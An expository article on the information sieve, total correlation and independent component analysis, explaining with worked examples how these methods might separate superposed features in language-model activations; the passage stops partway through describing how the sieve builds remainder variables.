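# The information sieve, independent component analysis and the recovery of superposed features in neural networks

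## Features mixed together in a network's activations

The information sieve is a statistical method that extracts the structure shared by many variables, one hidden factor at a time, without labels. Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan introduced it in 2016 for discrete data, and a version for continuous data followed the same year. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for a related task, unmixes signals by looking for linear combinations of the data that are as statistically independent as possible. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face a similar problem. A network's internal state seems to contain many properties of its input added together in one list of numbers, and researchers want to separate them.

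### Activations and the directions in them

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, at every layer, the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, much of the interest is in the residual stream, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as the model's central pathway for information. At each token position, the stream starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Each layer takes the current value, computes an update and adds it to the stream. The final value determines the scores for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, an early layer's update can reach any later layer directly.

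These vectors are easy to collect in bulk. For *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) recorded a million of them at each layer of three language models. The smallest model, GPT-2 Small, has 768 numbers in each vector. The vectors are harder to interpret, because a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated properties of the text. Properties of the input that a network represents are called features, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. The usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a fixed direction rather than a single number, and that the activation is roughly the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

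Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether activations in an image network add together. They gave the network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activations was close to the third. Over ten further examples, a small sample, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while sums of raw pixels showed no such effect. Addition alone cannot explain everything a network represents, however. As Klindt and colleagues note, "blue" plus "triangle" plus "red" plus "square" gives the same total whether the triangle is blue or red. A network that can tell those two scenes apart must store more than the four vectors.

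Suppose all the same that the additive picture holds well enough. Write x for an activation with n entries and s for the strengths of m features. Then

x = As,

where A is a table of numbers with n rows and m columns. Column j is the direction of feature j. Row i lists how much each feature contributes to entry i of the activation.

Engineers know this equation from blind source separation. Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different blend of their voices. The recordings are x, the voices are the sources s, and the mixing matrix A depends on where each person stands. The separation is called "blind" because the voices must be recovered from the recordings without knowing A. Klindt and colleagues list the "sources" of ICA and the "features" of interpretability research among several names for the same kind of hidden variable. In both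 settings, these variables can be recovered only up to order, sign and scale, since doubling a column of A and halving the matching source leaves x unchanged, as does relabelling the sources.

The comparison with voices is weak in one respect, because nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model. Voices exist before anyone records them, and an experimenter can record each one separately to check the answer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) discusses how to tell whether a learned set of directions is the real one. It proposes indirect tests, such as whether features found with a small dictionary of directions turn up again in every larger one, or in dictionaries fitted to different text. Passing such tests would show that a method is stable, but a stable method can still be wrong about what the network uses.

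### More features than dimensions

How hard the unmixing is depends first of all on the two counts, m and n.

When there are fewer features than dimensions, every feature can have a direction perpendicular to all the others. Even if the directions are not perpendicular, a linear readout recovers every strength exactly if A is known and no direction is a linear combination of the others. The same is true when there are as many features as dimensions, in which case A is square and s = A⁻¹x. Klindt and colleagues argue that networks represent hidden variables linearly, using a theorem that assumes equal numbers of features and dimensions.

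With more features than dimensions, A has no inverse. Some of the directions must overlap, and different combinations of strengths can produce the same activation. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, though usage varies. Klindt and colleagues use the term whenever a linear code has two directions that are not perpendicular, which can happen even with few features. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can read the features back. An entry that responds to several features is poor evidence of superposition. For example, if two features are stored along the two axes of a plane, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each entry respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back loses nothing.

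A network can use an arrangement with no inverse because its features are sparse, meaning that most are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single number, x = s₁ − s₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A positive x indicates the first feature and a negative x the second. This rule fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, the rule accounts for about 95 percent of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for only half, however rare the features become. Recovering the features accurately therefore requires a decoder with a nonlinear step.

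A network can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength t, readouts along the three directions give t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, they sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this state from one with no features present.

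Features also overlap in larger networks, but each overlap can be smaller. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with a residual stream 256 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. If every token had its own direction of length one, a classical bound implies that at least one pair would overlap with a cosine of 0.06 or more. Two directions with a cosine of 0.06 are nearly perpendicular, but each direction has 4,095 others to overlap with, and its squared overlaps with them would total at least 15 on average, against 1 for its overlap with itself. The readout therefore stays usable only if few features are present at once. Turner and colleagues found signs of this crowding in the weights. Along the direct path from input to output, the strongest connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions",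 which never follows "IN" in the training text. They see no reason for that weight to be large except that the connections have to share a narrow stream.

The degree of superposition in a layer has to be estimated. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, divide an effective number of features by the number of neurons, so that five features in two neurons score 2.5 and anything above 1 counts as superposition. In toy models, where the true value is known, their estimate correlates with it at 0.94. Networks they trained on small algorithmic tasks scored at or below 1, so superposition does not occur in every network. For real networks, the feature count comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, and any error in the autoencoder carries over into the count.

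### Measuring dependence in bits

Both ICA and the sieve need a number for how far a set of variables is from independence. Information theory builds it from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Two separate fair coins have a joint entropy H(X,Y) of 2 bits. If someone glues them together so that they always show the same face, the joint entropy falls to 1 bit, because the second coin adds no uncertainty.

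Mutual information is that shortfall:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The mutual information is 0 for the separate coins and 1 bit for the glued ones. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives an intermediate example, taken from the information theorist Aaron Wyner, in which the second coin is an unreliable copy of the first. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, the joint entropy is 1.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

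Total correlation extends the idea to any number of variables:

TC(X) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ).

Total correlation is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the variables are independent. For two variables it equals the mutual information, but for three or more it also measures dependence that no pair shows. If you toss two separate fair coins and write on a card whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero. But any two results determine the third, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) uses total correlation because mutual information captures only relations between pairs.

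Mixing creates total correlation. For example, an observer might see only the sum x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and the difference x₂ = s₁ − s₂ of two independent fair coin flips, s₁ and s₂, each scored 0 or 1. Each mixture takes three values, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The pair has a joint entropy of 2 bits because it determines both flips. The mixtures therefore have a total correlation of 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, whereas the sources had none. An observer who finds combinations of x₁ and x₂ with zero total correlation has recovered the coin flips.

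Activations are continuous, so their entropy uses an integral instead of a sum. Continuous entropy depends on the units of measurement and can be negative, but the units cancel in the total correlation, so rescaling each variable separately does not change it. Combining different variables can change it, as with the coins. The total correlation of an activation therefore depends on the choice of axes, and rotating the space can raise or lower it.

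### Common information

Total correlation measures how much dependence there is. Wyner asked in 1975 what it would take to explain it. Karakasis and Saad illustrate the idea with two microphones that record one speaker, each with its own background noise. The recordings resemble each other only because of the voice. Once the voice is known, one recording offers no further information about the other: the two are conditionally independent given the voice. Wyner's common information is the smallest amount of information that a hidden variable W can carry about X and Y while making them conditionally independent:

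C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;W), over all W for which X and Y are independent given W.

The example of the unreliable copy shows how common information differs from mutual information. W can be a hidden coin flip, with X and Y each a copy of it that is wrong about 5.3 percent of the time. The two copies then disagree one time in ten, as required, and their errors are independent given W. Wyner proved that this W is an optimal choice, so the common information is the 0.87 bits that W carries about the pair, while the mutual information is only 0.53 bits. Common information is never below mutual information, because a variable that accounts for all of the dependence must carry at least that much.

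The extension to many variables keeps the definition and asks that a single W make all of them independent at once. Total correlation gives a compact way to write the condition. Let

TC(X|Y) = H(X₁|Y) + … + H(Xₙ|Y) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ|Y),

where X now stands for all the observed variables, Y for the hidden one, and each entropy is the uncertainty left once Y is known. The variables are conditionally independent given Y exactly when TC(X|Y) = 0. For a hundred noisy copies of one coin, the coin itself meets the condition, because after it is known only unrelated errors remain.

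Finding the most succinct such Y is an unsolved problem in general. In *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables*, Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues (2016) instead fix the number of hidden factors and make TC(X|Y) as small as they can. Their linear sieve does this greedily, removing what each factor explains before extracting the next.

### The sieve's advantage and superposed features

Ver Steeg and colleagues report that their method solves a blind source separation problem "that cannot be solved with ICA". ICA cannot separate the sources because they are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve. Each observed variable is a noisy copy of exactly one source, and there are more variables than sources. Superposed features, by contrast, outnumber the entries of the activation, one entry may depend on many of them, and their strengths are far from Gaussian because they are usually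 zero. Whether the sieve can help here depends on whether the reason for its success still applies under these conditions.

No published study appears to have run the sieve on a language model's residual stream. The closest work is Kerby, White and Moon (2024), *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*. They studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using Linear CorEx, a method from Ver Steeg's group that also looks for linear factors behind total correlation but fits them jointly. They fitted it to a cluster of images made up mostly of fours and nines. Deleting the 50 first-layer units most closely tied to the leading factor, a quarter of that layer, lowered accuracy on the clusters rich in fours and nines and had little effect on most of the others. It is encouraging that the factor picked out units that matter for a particular task,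 but a group of units is not a feature direction, and the experiment had no known features to recover. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also uses total correlation, to split a network's representation space into subspaces that may each hold many directions. Liu and Han did study the residual streams of language models, but they used ICA there.

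## How independent component analysis works and where it fails

ICA starts from the mixing equation x = As and adds one assumption, that the sources in s are statistically independent. Its standard form has as many sources as observed variables, so A is square and has an inverse. ICA tries to find that inverse from the observations alone. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, divide the work into two preparatory steps and a search. Since the scale of a source is arbitrary, they fix the variance of every source at 1.

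### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts the mean from each observed variable. Whitening then transforms the variables so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The covariance matrix of the centred data can be written as C = EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix D holds the variance along each one. The whitened data are

v = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x.

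This turns the data onto those directions, divides by the standard deviation along each, and turns the data back.

The whitened data are still a linear mixture of the same sources, v = Rs, with a new mixing matrix R. Because the sources are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance of v is RRᵀ. Whitening makes this covariance the identity matrix, so R is orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. R can therefore only rotate or reflect the sources. A general n × n matrix has n² unknown entries, but an orthogonal one has only n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, so Hyvärinen and Oja describe whitening as solving half the problem. With two variables, only one angle remains unknown.

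The sum and difference of two fair coin flips show why that angle matters. After centring, the pair takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. The two variables are uncorrelated, so whitening only scales them by √2. They are still dependent, because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero, and their total correlation remains 1 bit. Rotating by 45 degrees moves the four points to (±1, ±1). Each coordinate is now one of the original coin flips, and the total correlation is zero.

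### The search for the least Gaussian directions

ICA finds the rotation by looking for directions along which the data look least Gaussian. This works because of the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. One die has a flat distribution, the total of two dice has a peak in the middle, and the total of ten is close to Gaussian. A mixture of sources is also a sum of independent variables, so it usually looks more Gaussian than a single source. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, identifies the assumption of non-Gaussianity as the fundamental difference between ICA and classical multivariate methods.

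Excess kurtosis gives a simple measure. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3,

where E stands for the average. A Gaussian variable scores 0, a fair coin scored ±1 has the minimum of −2, and variables that are usually near zero but occasionally large have positive values. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, works out the case of a variable that equals +a or −a with probability p each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p), which comes to 47 at p = 0.01. By this measure, a feature that is present in 2 percent of tokens is very far from Gaussian.

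Suppose y is a mixture c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ of independent sources, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Then

kurt(y) = c₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + … + cₙ⁴ kurt(sₙ).

The fourth powers of the weights add up to less than 1 unless a single weight is ±1 and the rest are zero. A mixture's kurtosis is therefore never larger in absolute value than that of the most extreme source, and Forré proves that the two are equal only when y is such a source. In the coin example, each flip has a kurtosis of −2, and an equal mixture of the two has a kurtosis of −1.

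Kurtosis has a practical weakness, since a few extreme observations can dominate a fourth power. FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, usually replaces the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly. For a direction w of length 1, it maximises

J(w) = (E[G(wᵀv)] − E[G(ν)])², with G(u) = log cosh u,

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. This objective also detects some departures that kurtosis misses. Forré's three-valued variable has an excess kurtosis of exactly zero at p = 1/6, but its average log cosh is 0.357, against 0.375 for a Gaussian.

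The search for non-Gaussian directions is also a search for low total correlation. Rotating continuous data does not change their joint entropy, so a rotation can lower the total correlation only by lowering the sum of the components' separate entropies. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with the same variance, so at fixed variance a component with lower entropy is less Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, for uncorrelated components, minimising total correlation is the same as maximising the sum of their non-Gaussianities, measured by how far each entropy falls below the Gaussian value. J(w) approximates that shortfall with little computation.

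FastICA starts from a random w and repeats the update

w ← E[v g(wᵀv)] − E[g′(wᵀv)] w,

where g is the derivative of G (here tanh) and g′ is the derivative of g. After each update it rescales w to length 1, and it stops when the direction no longer changes. The update is easiest to follow if G is u⁴/4. Written in terms of the weights on the sources, each step then replaces cⱼ with kurt(sⱼ) cⱼ³. Suppose two sources have equal kurtosis and the starting weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The ratio of the smaller weight to the larger is 0.75, and every step cubes it, giving 0.42, then 0.075, then 0.0004. After three steps, w picks out almost nothing but the first source.

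To find more components, FastICA can run again and, after every step, subtract from w its projection onto the directions already found. It can also update all the directions together and make them perpendicular again after each update. Both versions keep the components uncorrelated, which in whitened space means that their directions are perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, so standard ICA returns at most d components.

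### Comon's theorem and the Gaussian exception

Pierre Comon established in 1994 when this procedure has a unique answer. Suppose x = As, where A is invertible and the sources s are independent and not constant. If at most one source is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A and the sources up to order, sign and scale. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states the result as an equivalence, so uniqueness always fails with two or more Gaussian sources.

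The proof uses an older result, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two linear combinations of independent variables are independent, then any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. So if an unmixing matrix produces independent outputs, each non-Gaussian source can appear in only one of them. If only one source is Gaussian, it cannot appear in two outputs either, because it would be the only source they shared and would make them correlated. Every source therefore appears in exactly one output. Because the unmixing matrix is invertible, no output can be empty, so each output is one source, possibly rescaled.

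Two Gaussian sources escape this argument because their contributions to a correlation can cancel. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by any angle θ:

u₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ,
u₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

The joint density of the sources is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

It depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation changes neither distances nor areas, so u₁² + u₂² = s₁² + s₂², and the joint density of the new pair is

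p(u₁, u₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2).

This is again a product of two standard Gaussian densities, so u₁ and u₂ are independent too. Write Q for the rotation matrix. Then

x = As = (AQᵀ)(Qs),

and the observations fit the mixing matrix AQᵀ with sources Qs exactly as well as they fit A with sources s. That holds for every angle.

When the sources are Gaussian, the total correlation of the components is zero at every angle, so no amount of data and no better algorithm could identify the original sources from independence alone. In the fourth-power version of FastICA, kurt(sⱼ) cⱼ³ is zero for every Gaussian source, so the update gives no direction to follow. Recovering the sources requires a further assumption. For example, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, rule out the rotated alternatives by assuming that A contains many zeros.

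When more than one source is Gaussian, only those sources' columns of the mixing matrix A can't be identified. If three of ten sources are Gaussian, the columns for the other seven are still unique up to order and scale.

### More sources than observed variables

When sources outnumber observed variables, the problem is called overcomplete. The data can still be whitened, but as *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) explains, the new mixing matrix R is no longer orthogonal. R has a row for each of the n observed variables and a column for each of the m sources. Because it has more columns than rows, its columns cannot all be perpendicular, even though its rows are.

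This limits how much of each source a linear method can recover. The squared length of column j of R is the share of source j's variance that the best linear readout can explain. Because RRᵀ is the n × n identity matrix, the squared lengths of the m columns add up to n, so the average share is n/m. For 7,680 sources in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, that average is one tenth. For two features stored in one number, it is one half, which matches the limit Shi and colleagues found.

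A source can still stand out. Suppose the 7,680 sources each have an excess kurtosis of 47, and their columns have equal lengths and point in random directions. A readout along one of the columns then has an excess kurtosis of about 0.5, compared with about 0.02 for a readout in a random direction. FastICA could plausibly move towards such a column. However, it would return at most 768 components, so at least 6,912 sources would not get their own component. Later components would also have to be perpendicular to earlier ones, even where the true columns are not. Hyvärinen and Oja note that when the ICA model fails, the algorithm still returns the most non-Gaussian projections it can find. These projections may be informative, but there is no guarantee that each one is a source.

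The data contain much of what standard ICA misses here. Wang and Seigal cite a 2004 result that if no source is Gaussian and no two columns of the mixing matrix lie along the same line, the distribution of x determines the whole matrix, up to the order and scale of its columns. This holds for any number of sources, and Forré proves that it remains true when independent Gaussian noise is added to the observations.

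The extra information lies beyond the covariance. When the sources have variance 1, the covariance of x is the sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, where aⱼ is column j of A, and many different sets of columns give the same sum. The fourth-order cumulant of x, a table with four indices instead of two, has a similar form:

κ₄(x) = Σⱼ kurt(sⱼ) aⱼ ⊗ aⱼ ⊗ aⱼ ⊗ aⱼ.

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the table is a product of four entries of aⱼ. Unlike the covariance, this table can usually be split into such terms in only one way, if there are not too many of them. Algorithms for overcomplete ICA use this to recover the columns. But the table grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, it has about 14.6 billion distinct entries to estimate from the data.

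A single Gaussian source is harmless when A is square, but it can make A unidentifiable in the overcomplete case. Wang and Seigal give an example with two observed variables and three sources, where A has columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the third source is Gaussian, the column (1, 1) can be replaced by (1, 2) without changing the distribution of x, because some of the Gaussian variation can move from one source to another. They show that with one Gaussian source and n ≥ 4 observed variables, almost every A is identifiable for up to n(n − 1)/2 sources, which is 294,528 for n = 768. In their simulations with six to nine observed variables and exact cumulants, the error in the recovered matrix was low below this threshold and rose beyond it.

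In the overcomplete case, the mixing matrix may be recoverable, but the sources are not, because different combinations of source values can produce the same observation even when the matrix is known. Wang and Seigal therefore treat recovering the matrix and recovering the sources as separate goals. Abrahamsen and Rigollet (2018), in *Sparse Gaussian ICA*, make the same distinction and call recovery of the matrix alone "feature extraction". For a neural network, this would mean learning the features' directions without being able to determine, from the mixing equation alone, how strongly each feature is present in a given activation. Estimating those strengths would still require sparse features and a nonlinear decoder.

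Estimating even the directions can take an impractical number of observations. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies sources mixed into two observed variables along equally spaced directions. It treats the number of sources, their distribution, the spacing and the length of the mixing matrix's columns as known, so the only unknown is one angle, the rotation of the whole arrangement. For ten sources with an excess kurtosis of 4, the directions are 18 degrees apart. Estimating the rotation to within 4.5 degrees, with a success rate of at least 75 percent whatever the true angle, takes at least about 60 million observations.

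The cause is symmetry. In this arrangement, every direction in the plane has the same excess kurtosis, 0.6, so the fourth moments contain no information about the rotation, even though the data are visibly non-Gaussian. The lowest-order cumulants that depend on the rotation are of order 20, and they barely affect the distribution. Xiao and colleagues prove that the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of sources. Equal spacing in two dimensions is a deliberately hard case, and they show that uneven spacing, if known, can make the rotation visible in the covariance. Activation spaces also have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves far more room between directions. Still, the result shows that a proof of identifiability does not guarantee that a million activations are enough.

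### Sources that depend on one another

Features of text are unlikely to be independent. A passage in French is more likely than average to mention Paris, and a token cannot be both a verb and a comma. If the strengths of two features are correlated, the components cannot include both features, because whitening forces the components to be uncorrelated.

If the sources may depend on each other in any way, the data x = As do not determine the mixing matrix A, because x also equals (AB⁻¹)(Bs) for any invertible matrix B, and nothing favours s over Bs. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove that the mixing is identifiable if the sources are pairwise mean independent, and that no weaker condition is enough. Pairwise mean independence means that knowing the value of one source does not change the average of another. Two signals that grow loud at the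 same moments can satisfy this condition if their signs are set by separate coin flips. In the paper's simulations, a method that requires full independence can do worse on such data than one that assumes only mean independence, so standard ICA may fail even when the data are sufficient to identify the mixing.

The French example fails even the weaker condition, because the feature for Paris is stronger on average when the text is French. Separating such features requires another assumption, such as sparsity.

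### Searches that do not converge

FastICA can also fail when all its assumptions hold. Hyvärinen and Oja report that it converges very quickly on data that fit the ICA model, with no step size to tune, but real data fit the model only roughly. Liu and Han, for example, found that unmodified FastICA did not converge on most layers of GPT-2 Small. If the sources are non-Gaussian and the sample is large, the data contain enough information to recover the sources and the failure is in the search, so better preparation of the data or a different optimiser may help.

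Abrahamsen and Rigollet point out that whitening, the step before the search, is fragile when independent noise is added to the observations. The covariance then includes the noise, so whitening no longer makes the columns of the mixing matrix perpendicular, and the remaining transformation is not the rotation that the search assumes. Later methods correct for Gaussian noise, so this too is a limit of the standard procedure rather than of the data.

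Slow convergence can, however, mean that the data lack the information needed to separate the sources. Forré shows that when two sources are Gaussian, the estimate of a gradient-based ICA algorithm can drift along one direction of rotation because nothing pulls it back. Nearly Gaussian sources have a similar effect in a finite sample. With 1,000 observations, the measured excess kurtosis of a truly Gaussian variable typically varies by about 0.15 from sample to sample, so kurtosis cannot distinguish a source whose true value is 0.05 from a Gaussian. With a million observations, the variation falls to about 0.005 and the same source becomes detectable.

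## The information sieve, one layer at a time

The information sieve searches for hidden factors that explain why the observed variables depend on each other, one factor per round, whereas ICA searches for independent outputs. Ver Steeg and Galstyan call each round a layer in *The Information Sieve* (2016). Each layer is one pass of the algorithm over a data set and is unrelated to the layers of a neural network, so a researcher could run a ten-layer sieve on activations from a single transformer layer.

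### A factor that explains dependence

Given a factor Y, the dependence that remains among the observed variables is TC(X|Y). The factor has therefore explained

TC(X;Y) = TC(X) − TC(X|Y),

and each layer chooses Y to make this as large as possible. Writing out the entropies gives a second form:

TC(X;Y) = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X;Y).

The sum counts the information about Y in each variable separately, and the last term subtracts one copy. If four variables contain the same bit, a factor equal to that bit scores 4 − 1 = 3 bits. If only one variable contains it, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Noise found in only one variable therefore scores zero, however large it is.

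Ver Steeg and Galstyan illustrate this with three binary variables. X₁ and X₂ are the same fair coin flip, and X₃ is a separate one. A factor equal to X₁ scores 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 bit, which is all of the total correlation. A factor equal to X₃ scores 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. An older principle called InfoMax, which maximises I(X;Y), would rate the two factors equally, because each carries one bit about the data.

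The sieve is one of a family of methods based on correlation explanation (CorEx), the principle that a good representation explains as much of the dependence in the data as possible. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, introduced a version that learns several factors at once and assigns each observed variable to only one of them. They tested it on about ten thousand people's answers to a fifty-statement survey that psychologists had written to measure five personality traits. CorEx grouped the statements exactly by trait without being told how many groups to look for. ICA came close but made some errors. Ver Steeg and Galstyan point out that the traits are correlated, which violates ICA's assumption of independent sources. The survey also suits CorEx unusually well, since its designers meant each statement to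 measure a single trait.

A later overview, *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg, 2017), compares the objectives. ICA minimises TC(Y), the dependence among the factors. Common information requires a small TC(X|Y), the dependence that the factors leave unexplained. CorEx with one layer of factors minimises the sum of the two. With a single factor, there are no others for it to depend on, so TC(Y) is zero and only TC(X|Y) remains. The data fix TC(X), so minimising TC(X|Y) is the same as maximising TC(X;Y). The sieve is therefore the incremental form of CorEx, learning one factor at a time.

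### What a layer passes on

After finding a factor, the sieve has to remove its influence, or the next search would find it again. It replaces each variable Xᵢ with its remainder information X̄ᵢ, which must satisfy two conditions:

1. I(X̄ᵢ;Y) = 0: the remainder carries no information about Y.
2. H(Xᵢ|X̄ᵢ,Y) = 0: the remainder and Y together determine the original variable.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Replacing Xᵢ with a constant removes all information about Y, but also everything else in Xᵢ. Copying Xᵢ exactly preserves everything, including the dependence that the layer was supposed to remove.

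The next layer receives all the remainders and Y itself, so later factors can build on earlier ones. Let TC(X̄) be the total correlation of this whole collection:

TC(X̄) = Σᵢ H(X̄ᵢ) + H(Y) − H(X̄₁,…,X̄ₙ,Y).

By the first condition, H(X̄ᵢ) equals H(X̄ᵢ|Y). The joint entropy equals H(Y) + H(X̄₁,…,X̄ₙ|Y), so H(Y) cancels:

TC(X̄) = Σᵢ H(X̄ᵢ|Y) − H(X̄₁,…,X̄ₙ|Y).

By the second condition, once Y is fixed, each X̄ᵢ contains everything in Xᵢ. It may also contain some extra randomness, which the sieve draws separately for each variable. That randomness adds the same amount to the sum as to the joint entropy, so it cancels too. What remains is TC(X|Y), which is TC(X) − TC(X;Y). Hence

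TC(X) = TC(X̄) + TC(X;Y).

The dependence in the data splits exactly into the part that the factor explains and the part that goes on to the next layer. Write X⁽⁰⁾ for the original data and X⁽ᵏ⁾ for what layer k passes on. Applying the result r times gives

TC(X) = TC(X⁽ʳ⁾) + TC(X⁽⁰⁾;Y₁) + … + TC(X⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾;Yᵣ).

No layer has to increase the dependence among the variables, because a constant factor always gives a gain of zero. Each positive gain reduces the remaining dependence and cannot exceed it. When the remaining variables are independent, the largest possible gain is zero and the procedure stops.

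In practice, Ver Steeg and Galstyan stop when the search no longer finds a positive gain. Some dependence may still remain, because the search can miss a good factor and some kinds of dependence are hard to capture with one binary factor. For example, the two coins and the card that records whether they match have a total correlation of 1 bit, but a factor equal to any one of the three explains none of it. The best binary factor indicates whether one of the four possible outcomes occurred, such as two heads, and explains only 0.12 bits.

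The decomposition also connects the sieve to common information. For the continuous version, Ver Steeg and colleagues prove that

TC(X|Y₁,…,Yᵣ) ≤ TC(X⁽ʳ⁾).

If the variables in the last remainder are independent of one another, the factors together make the original variables conditionally independent, as Wyner's definition requires. The theorem does not show that these factors are the most succinct ones that do so.

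When the remainders meet the conditions only approximately, the equation becomes a pair of bounds:

−Σᵢ I(X̄ᵢ;Y) ≤ TC(X) − TC(X̄) − TC(X;Y) ≤ Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|X̄ᵢ,Y).

The left side measures how far the remainders are from meeting the first condition, and the right side measures how far they are from meeting the second. Both involve only one observed variable at a time, so a user can estimate the error even when TC(X) is impossible to measure.

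### Finding a binary factor

The 2016 algorithm works on variables with a finite number of values and usually looks for a factor with two. It first allows Y to be probabilistic, so the unknown is p(y|x), the probability of each value of Y given a full set of observed values x. For n binary variables, a complete table of these probabilities would have 2ⁿ rows. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that no such table is necessary, because every optimum has the form

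p(y|x) = (p(y) / Z(x)) · Πᵢ p(xᵢ|y) / p(xᵢ),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each variable contributes one ratio, which compares how common its value is under y with how common it is overall. The algorithm therefore needs only n small tables, one for each variable.

The right side of the formula depends on p(y|x) itself, so the algorithm iterates. It first gives each sample a random probability that Y = 1. It then uses these soft labels to estimate p(y) and each p(xᵢ|y), recomputes the labels from the formula, and repeats these two steps until the labels stop changing. The computation per update grows linearly with both the number of variables and the number of samples.

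The three-variable example shows how agreement between variables makes a factor grow. Suppose the random start links Y weakly to X₁, so that X₁ = 1 has probability 0.6 when Y = 1 and 0.4 when Y = 0. The same is true of X₂, which always equals X₁. Suppose X₃ is unrelated to Y. When X₁ and X₂ are both 1, the formula multiplies their two ratios, so the odds of Y = 1 become (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. Each further update squares the odds again, so they go from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1, 26 and 657, and after four updates Y is almost an exact copy of X₁. With a single variable in place of the matching pair, there would be only one ratio and the odds would stay at 1.5.

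*Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proves that these updates never lower the objective and that they converge to a stationary point. That point may be only a local optimum, so different random starts can give different factors. The paper also shows that the average of log Z(x) equals the objective at the solution. In the example, Z(x) is 2 for every sample, so the average is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, as expected. Finally, the sieve rounds Y to its more likely value for each sample, because the decomposition theorem assumes a deterministic factor.

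### Building the remainder

In the three-variable example, Y₁ determines X₁ and X₂, so their remainders are constant. X₃ carries no information about Y₁, so it passes through unchanged. The next layer receives two constants and two independent coin flips. No dependence remains among them, so the sieve stops. Coding the variables separately now takes two bits instead of the original three.

The remainder takes more steps to construct when Xᵢ is noisy. Suppose Xᵢ is 0 in 90 percent of cases when Y = 0, and 1 in 80 percent of cases when Y = 1. We can draw a bar of length 1 for each value of Y and divide it according to the probabilities of Xᵢ, with the likelier value first. The first bar has a boundary at 0.9 and the second at 0.8. Cutting both bars at both places divides each into three pieces, with lengths 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Each piece corresponds to one value of the remainder.

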